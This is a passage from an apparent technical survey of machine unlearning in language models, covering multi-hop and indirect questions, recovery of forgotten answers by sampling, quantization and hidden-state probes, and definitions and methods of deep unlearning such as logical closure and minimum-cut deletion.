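Before unlearning, when the model was asked directly who wrote The Shining, Stephen King's name appeared in the middle layers. For the two-hop question, which identified the book through its character Jack Torrance, "The Shining" appeared in layers 1 to 11 and "Stephen King" in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model almost completely failed to form King's name for the direct question, but for the two-hop question it still formed the book's title in early layers and King's name in late ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that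 unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, where the model retrieves answers to direct questions, and that the model can still use later layers to answer two-hop questions.

This evidence is thin. It comes from one example, which they chose because the direct question failed and the two-hop question succeeded. They describe the analysis as qualitative and leave a quantitative one to future work. Layers 12 to 32 include much of the middle of a 32-layer model, so the two routes are less separate than the explanation requires. The step-by-step result also counts against the explanation, because writing out the steps should have made the model use the disrupted route again.

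A simpler explanation is that the two-hop question leaves out the words "The Shining", much as questions without the word "Challenger" got past RMU on SUITE. A one-hop question that also avoids the title, such as "Who created Jack Torrance?", could separate the two explanations. If it succeeds as often as the two-hop question, the number of hops does not matter. To test the hidden-state account itself, researchers would need to check whether late-forming answers survive more often, using many facts, some that survived and some that did not. They could then disturb the later layers and see whether those answers disappear.

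### Six ways to combine facts

A question can also reach a fact indirectly without using a simple chain. Qian and colleagues built a benchmark around six patterns of reasoning, and their examples below illustrate five of them. The alias question is the one from UGBench quoted earlier.

| Pattern | Logical form | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A leads to B, B leads to C, so A leads to C | In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | Europe |
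| Rule applied to a case | If A then B; A; so B | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | Catching the Snitch |
| Rule applied backwards | If A then B; not B; so not A | Any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X won't. What follows? | X is not a student of Dumbledore |
| Alias | x is y, so what is true of x is true of y | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | Prince William or Prince Harry |
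| Shared property | x and y both have property A | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | Both are owls |
| Elimination | A or B; not A; so B | If the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | Fudge |

They wrote 500 questions of each type from MQuAKE's facts and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books, using GPT-4o with an instruction not to name the bridge entity. Then they tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. Their main score, forget quality, is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

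FQ = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning).

A score of 100% means the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and 0% means no change. A negative score means the model answers more of them correctly than before. The score is unrelated to TOFU's measure of the same name.

After unlearning with NPO, Llama should answer about the same share of direct questions and chains, although forget quality is higher on direct questions (71.9%) than on chains (60.6%). Llama answered 82.9% of MQuAKE's direct questions before unlearning, so it should answer about 82.9 × (1 − 0.719) = 23.3% afterwards. It answered only 65.8% of the multi-hop questions before unlearning, averaged over the six types, so its accuracy on chains should fall to roughly 65.8 × (1 − 0.606) = 25.9%. The same calculation gives 48.2% for rules applied backwards, where forget quality is 26.8%.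 The multi-hop figures are estimates because the starting accuracy of each type may differ from the average.

Here are the forget-quality scores for all six methods on Llama. Higher means more forgotten.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Backwards rule | Alias | Shared property | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 |
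| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 14.6 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | −43.9 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 |

PALU flattens the model's predictions at the tokens where a sensitive answer begins. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

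Qian and colleagues conclude that tests limited to direct questions and chains can overstate how much a model has forgotten. That holds for task vectors, which score 63.5% on chains and 27.6% on backwards rules. But multi-hop questions are not harder to forget in general. Across the three models, six methods and six patterns, they were forgotten more thoroughly than direct questions in 45 of 108 comparisons, less thoroughly in 62, and equally in one. Plain chains, the type Choi and colleagues studied, were forgotten more thoroughly in 8 of 18 comparisons. For instance, gradient ascent on Llama removed 82.8% of the accuracy on chains and 72.0% on direct questions.

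The hardest pattern to unlearn also depends on the method. On Llama, elimination questions resisted gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. The other three methods removed more than 70% of the accuracy on those questions but had little or no effect on answers that used rules.

Five of the 108 scores are negative. The most extreme is −54.8%, for attention shifting on rule questions, where the unlearned model answered 1.548 times as many questions correctly as the original. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the original model can have answered at most 65% of these questions correctly. Qian and colleagues do not explain the improvement. Unlearning a fact cannot make a model know it better, so the improvement must come from something else, such as how the model phrases its reply or how readily it follows the rule in the question. Such changes could presumably also lower accuracy.

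In their discussion of trade-offs, Qian and colleagues give PALU a forget quality of 93.0% on MQuAKE with Llama, but its highest score in the table above is 80.6%, and its direct score is 21.0%. The earlier comparison, in which PALU forgot the most and roughly halved the model's reasoning score, relied on the 93.0% figure and is therefore less reliable.

### Getting forgotten answers back

Qian and colleagues also tried three ways of recovering the answers to questions that the unlearned models had failed. The recovery rate is the share of those questions that the model then answered correctly.

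With **sampling**, they drew five replies per question and counted a success if any was correct. With **quantization**, they stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits, a reduction in precision that operators often make to save memory. This can undo unlearning because many methods change each weight only slightly, so the new weight can round to the same value as the original. In the remaining test, they repeated important words from the question, on the theory that unlearning had reduced the model's attention to them. The table gives the rates for Llama, rounded to whole percentages, with direct questions first and multi-hop questions second.

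| Method | Sampling | Quantization | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 56 | 86 / 89 | 52 / 63 |
| NPO | 49 / 59 | 82 / 82 | 31 / 34 |
| Task vectors | 33 / 44 | 39 / 47 | 13 / 17 |
| PALU | 4 / 6 | 4 / 13 | 1 / 2 |
| RMU | 74 / 76 | 59 / 76 | 59 / 60 |
| Attention shifting | 78 / 67 | 56 / 49 | 79 / 60 |

The quantization results are the most informative. After gradient ascent or NPO, rounding the weights restored correct answers to between 78% and 87% of the failed direct questions on all three models. Rounding cannot add a fact to a model, so both methods must have suppressed most of those facts while leaving them in the weights.

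Quantization recovered much less after some other unlearning methods. On Qwen3 32B, it recovered 0% of the direct questions after both PALU and attention shifting, and 1% and 4% of the multi-hop questions, respectively. The 0% rates could mean that nothing was left to recover or that quantization broke the model. Accuracy on retained questions after quantization would show which explanation is right.

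Multi-hop questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of the 54 comparisons across the three models, and the lower rate in 12. Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves the surrounding knowledge intact. But guessing would produce a similar pattern, at least for sampling. If a question asks for a continent and a model guesses evenly among six, at least one of five attempts will be right 1 − (5/6)^5 = 60% of the time. Names of people and places are much harder to guess. Applying the same three tests to facts the model never learned would show how much of the recovery comes from guessing.

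Attention shifting removed only 5.8% of Llama's accuracy on direct questions, so its 78% recovery rate under sampling describes a small set of questions that the model had only just begun to fail.

### What a correct answer to a chained question proves

All these experiments rely on the inference that a model that answers correctly still has the forgotten fact. An example from Choi and colleagues shows how this inference can fail. They asked which continent contains the country of origin of "the Castres Olympique sport's team", with "Europe" as the answer. Before any unlearning, the model named the United Kingdom as the country, where they expected France, and still answered "Europe". The question is also ambiguous, because Castres is a French club but plays rugby union, which began in England. Both readings lead to Europe, as would almost any guess about a rugby club with a French name,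 so a correct answer is very little evidence of which facts the model used.

The effect of such answers can be estimated. Let s be the share of target facts that survive unlearning, c the chance of a correct answer when the fact has survived, and g the chance when it hasn't. Then

accuracy = s·c + (1 − s)·g.

In Shah and colleagues' results, one-hop accuracy fell from 98.6% to 20.1%. If those answers could not be guessed, about 20% of the facts survived. If the same 20% survived for the longer questions, and c is taken from the scores before unlearning, a g of 9% would explain the 27.0% accuracy on two-hop questions and a g of 21% would explain the 33.9% on three-hop ones. The rise in accuracy with each hop could therefore come entirely from answers that did not use the forgotten fact. Nobody has measured g for these questions, though, so more facts may really be reachable through longer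 chains.

A model can also get the right answer by skipping the middle of the chain. Many web pages mention both Jack Torrance and Stephen King, so a model may have learned to connect the two names directly. It could then name the author of "the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance" without using the link between King and The Shining. That reply would be a leak if King wants the model to forget him, but it doesn't show that the model still knows he wrote The Shining.

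*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no web page connects. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with ordinary knowledge.

This makes one of Shah and colleagues' results puzzling. On TOFU's invented authors, Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.3% of two-hop questions and 78.6% of three-hop questions before unlearning. The model may have written out its reasoning, or many of the chains may have included an ordinary fact, such as which country a city is in. TOFU's answers also often mention several facts about an author together, which could have taught the model shortcuts. A correct answer after unlearning would mean something different in each case.

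Some questions give away part of the answer. Qian and colleagues' question about students of Dumbledore states the rule and the exception, so a model can answer it by logic without knowing anything about Harry Potter. Their question about Harry Potter's duties already says that he is a Seeker. An elimination question rules out a candidate, and when few are left, a guess is likely to be right. Three annotators reviewed 50 questions of each type and judged them high quality, but they checked whether each question could be broken down into the intended facts, not whether someone could answer it without those facts.

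Filtering out the questions a model failed before unlearning does not solve these problems and can make them worse. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 three-hop questions, 20 by chaining the facts and 20 by a shortcut. The filter keeps all 40. If unlearning then removes every target fact but leaves the shortcuts intact, the model still answers 20 of the 40 and scores 50%, even though no target facts survive. When a model finds real chaining harder, a larger share of the questions that pass the filter are ones it answered by a shortcut.

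### How well models can chain facts

A model that is poor at chaining facts may also fail a composed query while still knowing every fact in it, so the failure would not show that it has forgotten anything. Models' ability to chain facts has improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) measured how often models could answer chained questions correctly without writing any reasoning first. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

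Greenblatt designed the questions to limit guessing and shortcuts. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The two facts are unrelated, so no text is likely to connect them. Each template has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The intermediate answers are similarly varied. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that practically name the entity, such as "17th US president", because a model can treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson and skip a step.

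A tester could build unlearning questions on the same principles. If a model still names the right element after unlearning the age at which Tesla died, it has very probably used that age. However, small models, which most unlearning studies use, may answer too few of these questions before unlearning to give a useful score. Letting the model write out its steps would help, and would also show whether it states the unlearned fact along the way. For example, after gradient ascent with a retain loss, Choi and colleagues' model wrote that the Castres team was from France before it answered "Europe". The intermediate step is better evidence of what the model knows than the final answer is.

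Testers can also compare conditions in which only the target fact differs. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests the memory of AI assistants this way, asking the same question after two versions of a conversation, one of which includes a request to forget. Without the request, the assistant should answer "In which field do I plan to continue my education?" with critical care nursing. With the request, it should say that the information is unavailable. It gets credit for forgetting only if it could answer in the version without the request, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit.

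For knowledge in a model's weights, the equivalent control is a reference model, whose accuracy on the same chained questions gives the missing g. The reference model may still answer some questions by inferring the fact from others it did learn. Other researchers have used a separate language model to judge when the remaining facts allow such an inference.

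## Inferring a deleted fact from related facts that remain

A model can fail every question about a deleted fact, however worded, and still reveal related facts that imply it. Suppose a model has unlearned that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If its answers still identify Xavier Ross as both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can infer that Wyatt is her child.

A user can infer a deleted fact by asking the model two ordinary questions and combining the answers, whereas in a composed query the model combines the facts itself and states the result. A model that fails every composed query may therefore still leak the deleted fact. Qian and colleagues make the same distinction between their benchmark and "deep unlearning", which concerns what someone could deduce from the facts a model retains.

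### Logical closure and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave the idea an exact definition. Let K be the set of triples a model knows and R a set of rules for deriving new triples. The logical closure Ω(K, R) is everything that follows from K under those rules. To find it, apply the rules to K, add whatever they produce, and repeat until nothing new appears. If U is the set of facts the model has lost, then it has deeply unlearned the target k when

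k ∉ Ω(K without U, R).

Their example involves the Ross family. With one more rule added, suppose the model knows four facts:

- T, the target: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
- F: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- H: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- W: (Xavier Ross, wife, Camila Flores)

There are two rules. The inverse rule is that if X's wife is Y, then Y's husband is X. The two-step rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

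| Facts deleted | What the rules still give | Deeply unlearned? |
|---|---|---|
| T | H and F give T | No |
| T and H | W gives H, then H and F give T | No |
| T and F | Nothing new | Yes |
| T, H and W | Nothing new | Yes |

The last two deletions are both minimal, because restoring any one of the deleted facts would make the target inferable again. They differ in size, so a minimal deletion is not necessarily the smallest one. One removes the fact about Wyatt's father and the other removes a marriage, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

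The second row shows why inverse rules matter. Because of the reversal curse, a model that knows Xavier's wife is Camila may be unable to say who Camila's husband is, but any reader told the first fact can infer the second.

The definition depends on the accuracy of its rules. In real life, Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, in which case the two-step rule gives a false answer. Deep unlearning is also stricter than matching a retrained reference model, which could have learned F and H from other sentences.

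### How much a model loses when it forgets deeply

Wu and colleagues built a dataset called EDU-RELAT to test this. It has 100 invented people, 400 facts about how they are related, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about family relationships. They used invented families because real knowledge bases have too many gaps. For example, they found cases where one country was listed as a neighbour of another but not the other way round.

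They score a method in two ways. Let U* be a minimal deletion, such as T and F above. Then

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal deletions,

accuracy = the share of facts outside the best-matching U* that the model still knows.

Finding the best match exactly can be too slow, so the procedure generates many minimal deletions at random. For each way of deriving the target, it deletes one of the facts involved. It then does the same for the facts it has deleted, and finally restores any fact that it did not need to delete. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, this produced between 6 and 17 different minimal deletions.

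The researchers fine-tuned four models on the dataset and had each unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, at increasing strength. The table shows the average results for the two larger models.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy at recall of 0.8 or more | Llama 2 7B: recall at accuracy of 0.8 or more | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama 3 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
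| NPO | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Task vectors | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Gradient ascent could make a model forget the target fact alone with little other damage. But when recall had to reach 0.8, even the best result in the table had the model lose 23% of its other facts, or about 160 of 700, to delete one. A fourth method, Who's Harry Potter (WHP), did much worse.

Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because a recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning. Any deletion that blocks every derivation of the target contains a complete minimal deletion, so exact recall is 1 if and only if deep unlearning succeeds. In the family example, a model that forgets T and H has a recall of 2/3, and the target can still be deduced.

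However, the task was harsh because the methods trained only on the target fact, with no retain loss and no information about which other facts supported it. Deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten facts, and nothing in the loss would make forgetting spread to the supporting ones.

The question format may also have added to the damage. A typical question, "Who is Quentin Perry to Richard Perry?", has the answer "Child". Training against that answer could make the model less likely to output "Child" for anyone, similar to the shortcut unlearning that FaithUn detects. After gradient ascent on the Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for the biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to family facts being closer to the targets.

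Two of the ten rules they list for inferring that one person is another's child are wrong as printed. One concludes that a man is someone's child because his wife is. This is probably a misprint, since their worked example uses a correct rule, but if the code uses the same rules as the list, some of the minimal deletions are wrong too.

### When the supporting facts are uncertain

Fixed rules work better for family trees than for most other knowledge. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a company's chief executive. A model that has unlearned who holds the job may still generate statements that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these statements proves the answer, but together they make it likely. The model may also assign less than full confidence to each one.

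Their test, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, therefore attaches a confidence level to every fact and replaces the rules with a judge. It has three steps:

1. Starting from the target's subject, they ask the unlearned model about possible connections to nearby entities in YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to each.
2. They keep the facts the model accepts with enough confidence, and then keep only those on paths of up to three steps from the subject to the object.
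3. A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives this graph and rates how well it supports the target, from 0 (impossible to infer) to 5 (almost certain).

Confidence is measured by the entropy of the three answer probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when the model is certain. The cut-off is 1, so a fact is admitted even if the model is split evenly between "Yes" and "No". Llama 3 8B's raw probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.475, and rescaling them reduced this gap to 0.031.

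The effectiveness score is the average relative drop in the judge's rating, (before − after) / before. Wei and colleagues calculated it twice, once showing the judge only the target fact and once showing it the whole graph. They unlearned 200 facts from each of two models. The last column below shows how many answers about neighbouring facts outside the graph stayed the same.

| Model and method | Format of the forget set | Target alone | Whole graph | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
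|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Sentences | 0.18 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB | Questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | Sentences | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+ | Sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. The NPO rows report runs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed.

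Testing the target alone overestimated forgetting in all 40 settings, though usually not by much. The score was lower with the whole graph, by more than 30% in 27 settings, but the absolute gap averaged about 0.09 on a scale whose maximum is 1. The percentages can mislead because many methods had barely made the model forget the target. For example, NPO's score fell 94%, from 0.18 to 0.01, but the larger problem is that it scored only 0.18 when the target was tested alone.

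The best balance in the table, from NPO trained on questions, is somewhat suspect. Only 6% of the original supporting facts remained, while 94% of the neighbouring answers stayed the same. The second figure counts an unchanged "No" or "Unknown" as preserved knowledge. A model that had only become less likely to answer "Yes" in this question format, which the forget set also used, could score well on both measures.

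Some of the inferences are also weak. The model unlearned that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but still output that the township borders Bernardsville, which is in that county. Wei and colleagues count the deleted fact as inferable, although neighbouring towns can be in different counties.

### Should the judge use its own knowledge?

Wei and colleagues told the judge to treat the supplied facts as true and to use nothing else, so that what it had learned in training would not affect its rating. One of their targets, for example, is that Ptolemy VIII married Cleopatra II of Egypt, which a large language model has probably already learned. If the judge could use that, it would rate the target as certain even when nothing from the unlearned model supported it.

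They read the judge's reasoning for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. Zero cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a score. They also hid random parts of the graphs for the same 50 targets and compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students. They report a strong correlation but give no figure.

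The disagreements show how odd the rule can be. One target fact was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The judge gave it 1 and the human rater gave it 4, based on this chain from the unlearned model: Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and Pineville is in Iredell County. The human rater followed the instructions, even though the chain reaches a true conclusion through false steps. A county cannot be inside a town, and a real user would probably reject the chain, but Wei and colleagues treat the low score as the judge's mistake.

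Human raters also make mistakes. In a graph of 47 facts, one rater overlooked the target itself and gave a score of 0, while the judge gave 5.

A judge can't set aside all of its knowledge. The judge here accepted that Benjamin Butler was affiliated with the Greenback Party because the graph recorded that he "participated in" it, an inference that requires knowing how political parties work. The practical distinction is between general knowledge of this kind, which any user has, and specific facts about the people or places in question.

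Users have some of those specific facts too. If Camila and Xavier's marriage is in a public register, a user needs only Wyatt's father from the model. Let B stand for what the user already knows, G for the facts the unlearned model still gives, and f for the judge's rating of the target e. The model's own contribution is then

f(G and B, e) − f(B, e).

When B is empty, this is close to what Wei and colleagues measure. A tester could fill B with public facts and ask the judge to rate the target with and without the model's help. If the rating is already 5 without that help, unlearning cannot protect the fact. Neither Wei and colleagues nor the later work on cutting paths reports this comparison. The problem doesn't arise with invented people, because the judge can't already know about them.

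### Whether well-connected facts leak more

If supporting facts keep a target alive, facts with many connections should be harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, looked for such a pattern. (This is a different team from the one behind *The Unlearning Mirage*.) They built one graph of people, places and events from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking entities that appear together in the text. They then scored each question by the entities it names:

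score = Σ (mentions of the entity in the question) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity).

A question scores high if it names many well-connected characters. Four models with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters answered 1,200 questions on each subject, before and after unlearning with two methods. One method, WHP, retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's other predictions close to the original ones.

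| Condition | Correlation between a question's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

The sign changed after gradient ascent for all four models on both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. They suggest that WHP hides the answer but leaves the underlying connections in place. The correlations are modest, and even one of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

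To test for a causal effect, they rewrote questions to change the score while keeping the meaning, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. Raising a low score increased recall after WHP from 0.11 to 0.69 but reduced it after gradient ascent from 0.13 to 0.04. However, this experiment changed the wording of the question, not the model's knowledge, and naming another character also gives the model another clue. The experiment therefore shows that naming more entities affects recall, but not that well-connected facts survive.

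Another of their results conflicts with this. Questions framed as coming from an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores, so they should have produced less recall than plain questions after gradient ascent. Instead, they produced 5 to 17 percentage points more on every model and both subjects. Shah and colleagues argue that framing has its own effect, but their regression also gives authority framing a negative effect on recall, so a separate framing effect does not explain the increase.

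They also trained a classifier to predict, before unlearning, which questions a model would still answer. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it did not, the classifier ranked the first higher 83% of the time. This figure makes the classifier sound more useful than it is, because part of its success comes from telling original models from unlearned ones. A third of the 28,800 responses came from models that had not unlearned anything, and the classifier's input identified them.

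The graph also records which entities appear together, not which facts imply others. Two senators may appear together in dozens of articles without any fact about one following from facts about the other. To find out whether someone could deduce a deleted fact, a tester has to look for the facts that would support it.

### Cutting the supporting paths

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) turns that search into an unlearning method called DUMIC. It queries the original model about the target's subject, then about the entities in the replies, and repeats this until it reaches the target's object. It also follows entities that appear in the model's hidden states but not in its replies, which raised the number of usable paths on Gemma 4 31B from 828 to 1,376. A language model then discards paths that don't support the target, again using only the facts supplied.

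The last step chooses which facts to remove. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and the model holds these four supporting facts with the confidence shown:

| Path | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur, their father | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Through Molly, their mother | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Removing one fact from each row blocks both paths. DUMIC picks the blocking set with the lowest total confidence, known as a minimum cut. Here it would remove the two links to Ginny, which have a total confidence of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, compared with 3.35 for all four links. The facts that Arthur and Molly are Ron's parents would remain in the model.

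The researchers used 100 facts from Harry Potter as targets and compared three forget sets. For Qwen3.5 27B, one set had only the targets, one had the targets and all 516 supporting facts that the search had found, and one had the targets and the 136 facts in the cuts. They then scored how far each supporting path in a separate reference graph had weakened. A path scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Each cell in the table gives the average path score, followed by the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same.

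| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, gradient ascent | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, NPO with retain loss | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B, NPO with retain loss | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

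Using gradient ascent to remove every supporting fact badly damaged Gemma. All of its neighbouring answers changed and its score on a reasoning benchmark fell to zero, although its MMLU score fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Its perfect path score is therefore weak evidence that it lost the supporting facts specifically. The cut avoided this damage and still weakened more paths than training on the targets alone.

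Part of that advantage comes from the larger forget set. When the researchers expanded the targets-only set to the same 236 examples on Qwen, its average path score across five methods rose from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 for the cut. About half of the gain therefore came from more training and the rest from the cut. The cut also changed more neighbouring answers than the expanded set did, for all five methods.

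The path score is an average, but deep unlearning requires blocking every path. The reference graph has about 32 paths per target for Qwen, so a score of 0.93 could leave two of them fully open, and a user needs only one. The search can also miss paths, which the cut then can't block. It found at least one path for 96% of Qwen's targets and 93% of Gemma's. With 200 targets, the average score fell to 0.73.

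### The cost in true and harmless facts

One objection to deep unlearning is that it removes supporting facts that nobody asked the model to forget, such as who Ginny's father is. These facts are true, often harmless, and frequently about someone else. The more connected a fact is, the more supporting facts deep unlearning must remove, and a famous fact such as who wrote The Shining has supporting facts all over the web.

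The usual scores don't count the loss of supporting facts. Wu and colleagues leave the minimal deletion out of their accuracy measure, while Wei and colleagues and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* leave supporting facts out of the neighbouring questions. A method can therefore be designed to delete the facts about who Ginny's parents are without lowering its score. A fair report would list the supporting facts removed and count them as a separate loss.

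Deep unlearning does not have to delete many extra facts. In the DUMIC results, deleting an average of 1.4 extra facts per target was enough to cut the inference paths found, compared with 5.2 for removing every supporting fact. But current methods also damage facts that were not chosen for deletion, so a short list does not guarantee little damage. Gradient ascent with the cut changed a quarter of Qwen's answers about neighbouring facts.

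Whether the remaining loss of related facts is acceptable depends on the deletion request. Losing one or two facts about a relative may be reasonable when the target is a private person's medical history. It is harder to justify when anyone can look up the target fact, because the model loses information and the user can still find the answer.

The same consideration should guide the choice between minimal deletions. If Camila's marriage is public, deleting H and W achieves nothing, since a user can supply the marriage and get Wyatt's father from the model. Deleting F protects the target, provided Wyatt's father is not public as well. DUMIC bases its choice on the model's confidence, not on what is public. These two criteria may often agree, since models tend to have lower confidence in facts that few web pages mention, but nobody has tested whether DUMIC's deletions would stop a user who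 already knows some of the facts.

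## Reading forgotten facts from a model's hidden states

Every test so far depends on a model's written answers. A person who has the model's weights can also inspect its hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. In several studies, researchers recovered forgotten material from those numbers after the replies had stopped revealing it.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a hidden state for every token and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the decoder converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. This step discards a lot of the information in the hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites studies that recovered factual knowledge from hidden states, and even the right answer when the model had made up its reply.

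A probe is a small model trained to read such information. The simplest kind is linear. From a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to look for factual knowledge. The researchers pair each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, run each pair through the model and record the hidden state at the last token. They train a separate probe on each layer to tell the correct pairs from the wrong ones. They choose the best layer using one set of questions and report the result on another. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random correct pair above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

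A probe that succeeds on new questions shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the model's hidden states, but the model may still never use or state it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's hidden states corresponds to whether a mathematical problem is solvable, and a different direction corresponds to whether the model says it is.

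Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe detects in its hidden states. They trained probes to recognise text that Pythia-70M, a small open model, had memorised. Then they removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at the layer where the probe worked best. At that layer, the probe's lead over a control test fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model still recited the text. On average, the probability of each token fell by at most 11%.

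A failed probe proves little too, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

### Decoding answers from every layer

In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a probe that generates text. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a copy of the model's decoder to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%.

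| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | What the probe had to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Answers about 20 invented authors |
| MUSE news | Llama 2 7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Continuations of articles, and answers about them |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr 7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Open-ended answers to the multiple-choice questions |

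SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and SURE and SAM are meant to make forgetting harder to reverse.

On the news articles, NPO, SURE and SAM reduced the model's score for reciting the text from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but the probes still recovered wording from several layers. On questions about the articles, the probes in the last layers outscored the model's replies for every existing unlearning method. The pattern was similar on TOFU and WMDP.

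Reisizadeh and colleagues plot the amounts recovered at each layer but do not list them. In one of their examples, the question is in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the correct answer is 2005. After NPO, the model's output was "2004", but the probe at layer 28 produced "2005".

The text-writing probe recovered more from Zephyr after RMU than after NPO or SimNPO, even though linear probes had suggested that little was left after RMU. Zephyr also did worse on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after RMU than after the other two methods.

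*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's hidden states for the same text before and after unlearning. The hidden states stayed almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only near the end. This is consistent with the fact surviving unlearning, but doesn't show it on its own, because two nearly identical hidden states can still differ in the small part that encodes a fact.

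### Why the output can hide what the hidden state contains

Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between the decoder's scores. If moving the hidden state along some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, so the hidden state can carry information along v without affecting the output.

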